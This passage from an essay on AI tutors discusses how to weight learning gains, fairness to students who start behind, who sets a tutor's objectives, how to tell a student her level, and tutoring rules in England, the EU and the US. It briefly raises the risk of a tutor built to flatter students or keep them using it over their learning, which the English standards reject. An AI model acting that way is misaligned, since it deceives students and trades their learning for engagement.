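The objective can also favour students who learn quickly, because adding up gains across a school ignores who makes them. Suppose an hour with a human helper adds 2 to one student's weighted gain and 1 to another's. To maximise the total, the school would give every hour to the first student. An AI tutor can talk to both at once, but helpers and computers are still limited, and developers have limited effort to divide among different kinds of students. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement, as *The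 Assistance Dilemma* does, makes this worse, because it favours students who start higher.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) distinguishes equality, where every group gains the same amount and so the gap stays constant, from equity, where those who start lower gain more and the gap closes. Mindspark in Rajasthan came close to equality. To catch up, the girl would have to gain more than her classmates.

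A developer could give more weight to gains by students who start behind, or guarantee them a minimum amount of help. But the gap between these students and stronger ones is a poor measure on its own, because it also shrinks when strong students learn less. Schools should see the gains for each starting level. These figures should include students who stopped using the tutor, because otherwise the average could rise just because struggling students quit.

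Some parents may think it unfair for two classmates to get different lessons. Test designers have faced a similar question. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes how ideas of fairness in testing have moved from treating everyone the same towards treating people according to their needs. Adaptive tests do this by choosing questions to suit each person.

### Who sets the weights

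The expected gain from a lesson is a question of fact, and test results can correct a wrong estimate. The weights are partly a judgement about what matters. Data can show that percentages depend on equivalent fractions, but not whether this girl should care more about percentages or about passing algebra. People could disagree widely about the weights and still agree that the class's lesson should wait in her case. The choice between equivalent fractions and two-step equations is much closer, so it depends on who sets the weights.

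A state already sets weights when it writes a syllabus and an exam. If it gives weight only to the current grade's material, the tutor's objective reverts to covering the syllabus, and the tutor will behave much like the teachers in Bihar who went back to the textbook. A state could instead require every school to give reading and basic arithmetic a minimum weight. This would protect students who are far behind without dictating the rest of their lessons.

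Teachers know when the exams are and what the class will study next, so they are well placed to adjust the weights during the year. They are less reliable at judging students' levels, since most teachers tested in Maharashtra overestimated their students. A teacher who disagrees with the tutor's estimate should be able to order a new test, but shouldn't replace the result with their own opinion.

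Parents may care most about a certificate, especially if their child is likely to leave school soon. That is a good reason to give the exam more weight, provided the parents know how far behind their child is. Otherwise, a parent who asks for grade 8 work may not realise how little the child will learn from it.

The student has the strongest claim to a say in what the tutor should aim for, because she has to do the work. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) distinguishes individualised learning, where students move through fixed material at different speeds, from personalised learning, where their interests also shape the goals and activities. Burns thinks many products that promise personalised learning provide only individualised learning.

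Giving her a choice can also increase what she learns. Suppose she has a 60% chance of finishing the lesson on equivalent fractions, which feels childish to her, and a 90% chance of finishing one on two-step equations. The expected values are 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 for fractions and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for equations, so the lesson she prefers is now the better one. But if she could choose anything, she might choose to have her homework done for her. A sensible compromise is to let her pick among the lessons with the highest values and give her more freedom as she gets older.

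If nobody else sets the weights, the developer's defaults apply. A company may earn more from a tutor that students enjoy or use for longer, so it has a reason to choose defaults that favour use over learning. The company should publish its defaults and let schools change them. This is easier if an ordinary program, rather than a language model, holds the weights and picks the lesson. When Steiner and Hochweber changed the order of the tasks on a list, the language models' recommendations changed in about 15% of cases, and a teacher would struggle to find out why.

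### What to tell the student

A grade 8 student who hears that she is at a grade 4 level may conclude that she is stupid and stop trying. But if she weren't told, she would wonder why her exercises don't match her lessons, she couldn't challenge a wrong placement, and she might plan for an exam or a course she has little chance of passing. Her school marks may not show that she is behind, since schools in Rajasthan gave high marks even to students who were years behind.

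The tutor can be honest without giving her a single grade. It could tell her that she can add fractions with the same denominator, that the next step is equivalent fractions, and that she needs three skills before the class's equations will make sense. This is also more accurate than a single grade, because she may be at a grade 4 level in fractions and higher in other topics. The tutor should tell her that the result is an estimate, when it last tested her, and how to retake the test. If she asks what grade the work comes from, it should tell her.

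Her parents and teacher need to know how many grades the gap spans, since they may have to decide about exams and extra help. Her level shouldn't appear on a shared screen or in a class ranking, because her classmates don't need to know it.

The law may require some of this. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product standards for England updated in January 2026, reminds developers that people have a right under British data protection law to information about automated decisions and profiling, including the logic behind a decision and its likely consequences. It is unclear whether choosing the next exercise counts as such a decision, but using the result to move a student to a lower class would be much more serious.

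### What governments have asked for

The English standards come close to ruling out a tutor that tries only to please the student. Under these standards, a product shouldn't flatter students or try to keep them using it for longer. By default it should ask for an attempt before giving help, start with hints, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them.

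The Department for Education allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge. A lesson on equivalent fractions for a grade 8 student might qualify as review, even though she is learning them for the first time. The exception matters because a student who doesn't know how to begin may need a worked example before she can make a genuine attempt. The standards also require developers to publish a plan with outcome measures, but let them choose the measures. A company could choose the delayed, multi-grade test proposed here or something much easier to satisfy.

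The British government is also paying for new tutors. Its programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, describes eight teams working with schools on tools that could eventually support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15). The tools must follow the national curriculum and fit in with lesson content, but also let pupils work "at a level that suits them" and show teachers where pupils have gaps.

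These aims are compatible if "curriculum" includes the earlier years. If it means only the current year's lessons, a tutor would have to avoid the material that pupils who are far behind need most. The government is developing a benchmark for curriculum-aligned teaching, and it will matter whether a lesson on Year 5 fractions counts as aligned when a Year 9 pupil needs it. According to the press release *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, suppliers will report on their own impact at the end of the pilot. The government also plans trials in schools, which should provide better evidence.

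In the European Union, the main issue is how a school uses the level that a tutor finds. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), tutors that adjust the difficulty of material and give feedback generally aren't high-risk. Tools that schools use to place students in a beginner, intermediate or advanced course are high-risk, because a mistake could harm a student's opportunities. Teachers and other responsible staff make the final decision.

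This fits the evidence that long-term placement in a lower course is riskier than spending some hours on earlier material. But a tutor that keeps a student on grade 4 and 5 work for a whole year is hard to classify. It adjusts difficulty, which suggests low risk, yet the draft also treats choosing a student's next course or training module as high-risk. Developers have some time to find out, because the rules for high-risk systems in education don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

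American guidance emphasizes results more. EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Department of Education told states and school districts to ask whether a tool works, why, for whom and under what conditions. The department recommended independent evaluations, including randomized trials, but made no binding rules. Reporting gains by starting level would help show whom a tool works for, since an average can hide a group that learned nothing.

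The department also praised five states for exploring contracts that depend more on performance and less on how much students use a product. How such a contract measures performance would in effect set the tutor's weights. If a district paid for each student who reached grade level by the end of the year, a company would earn the most by helping students who were just below it. It would earn nothing for a student who rose from a grade 4 level to a grade 6 level but was still below her own grade. A district that wants companies to teach her too should pay for gains on a test that covers those levels.
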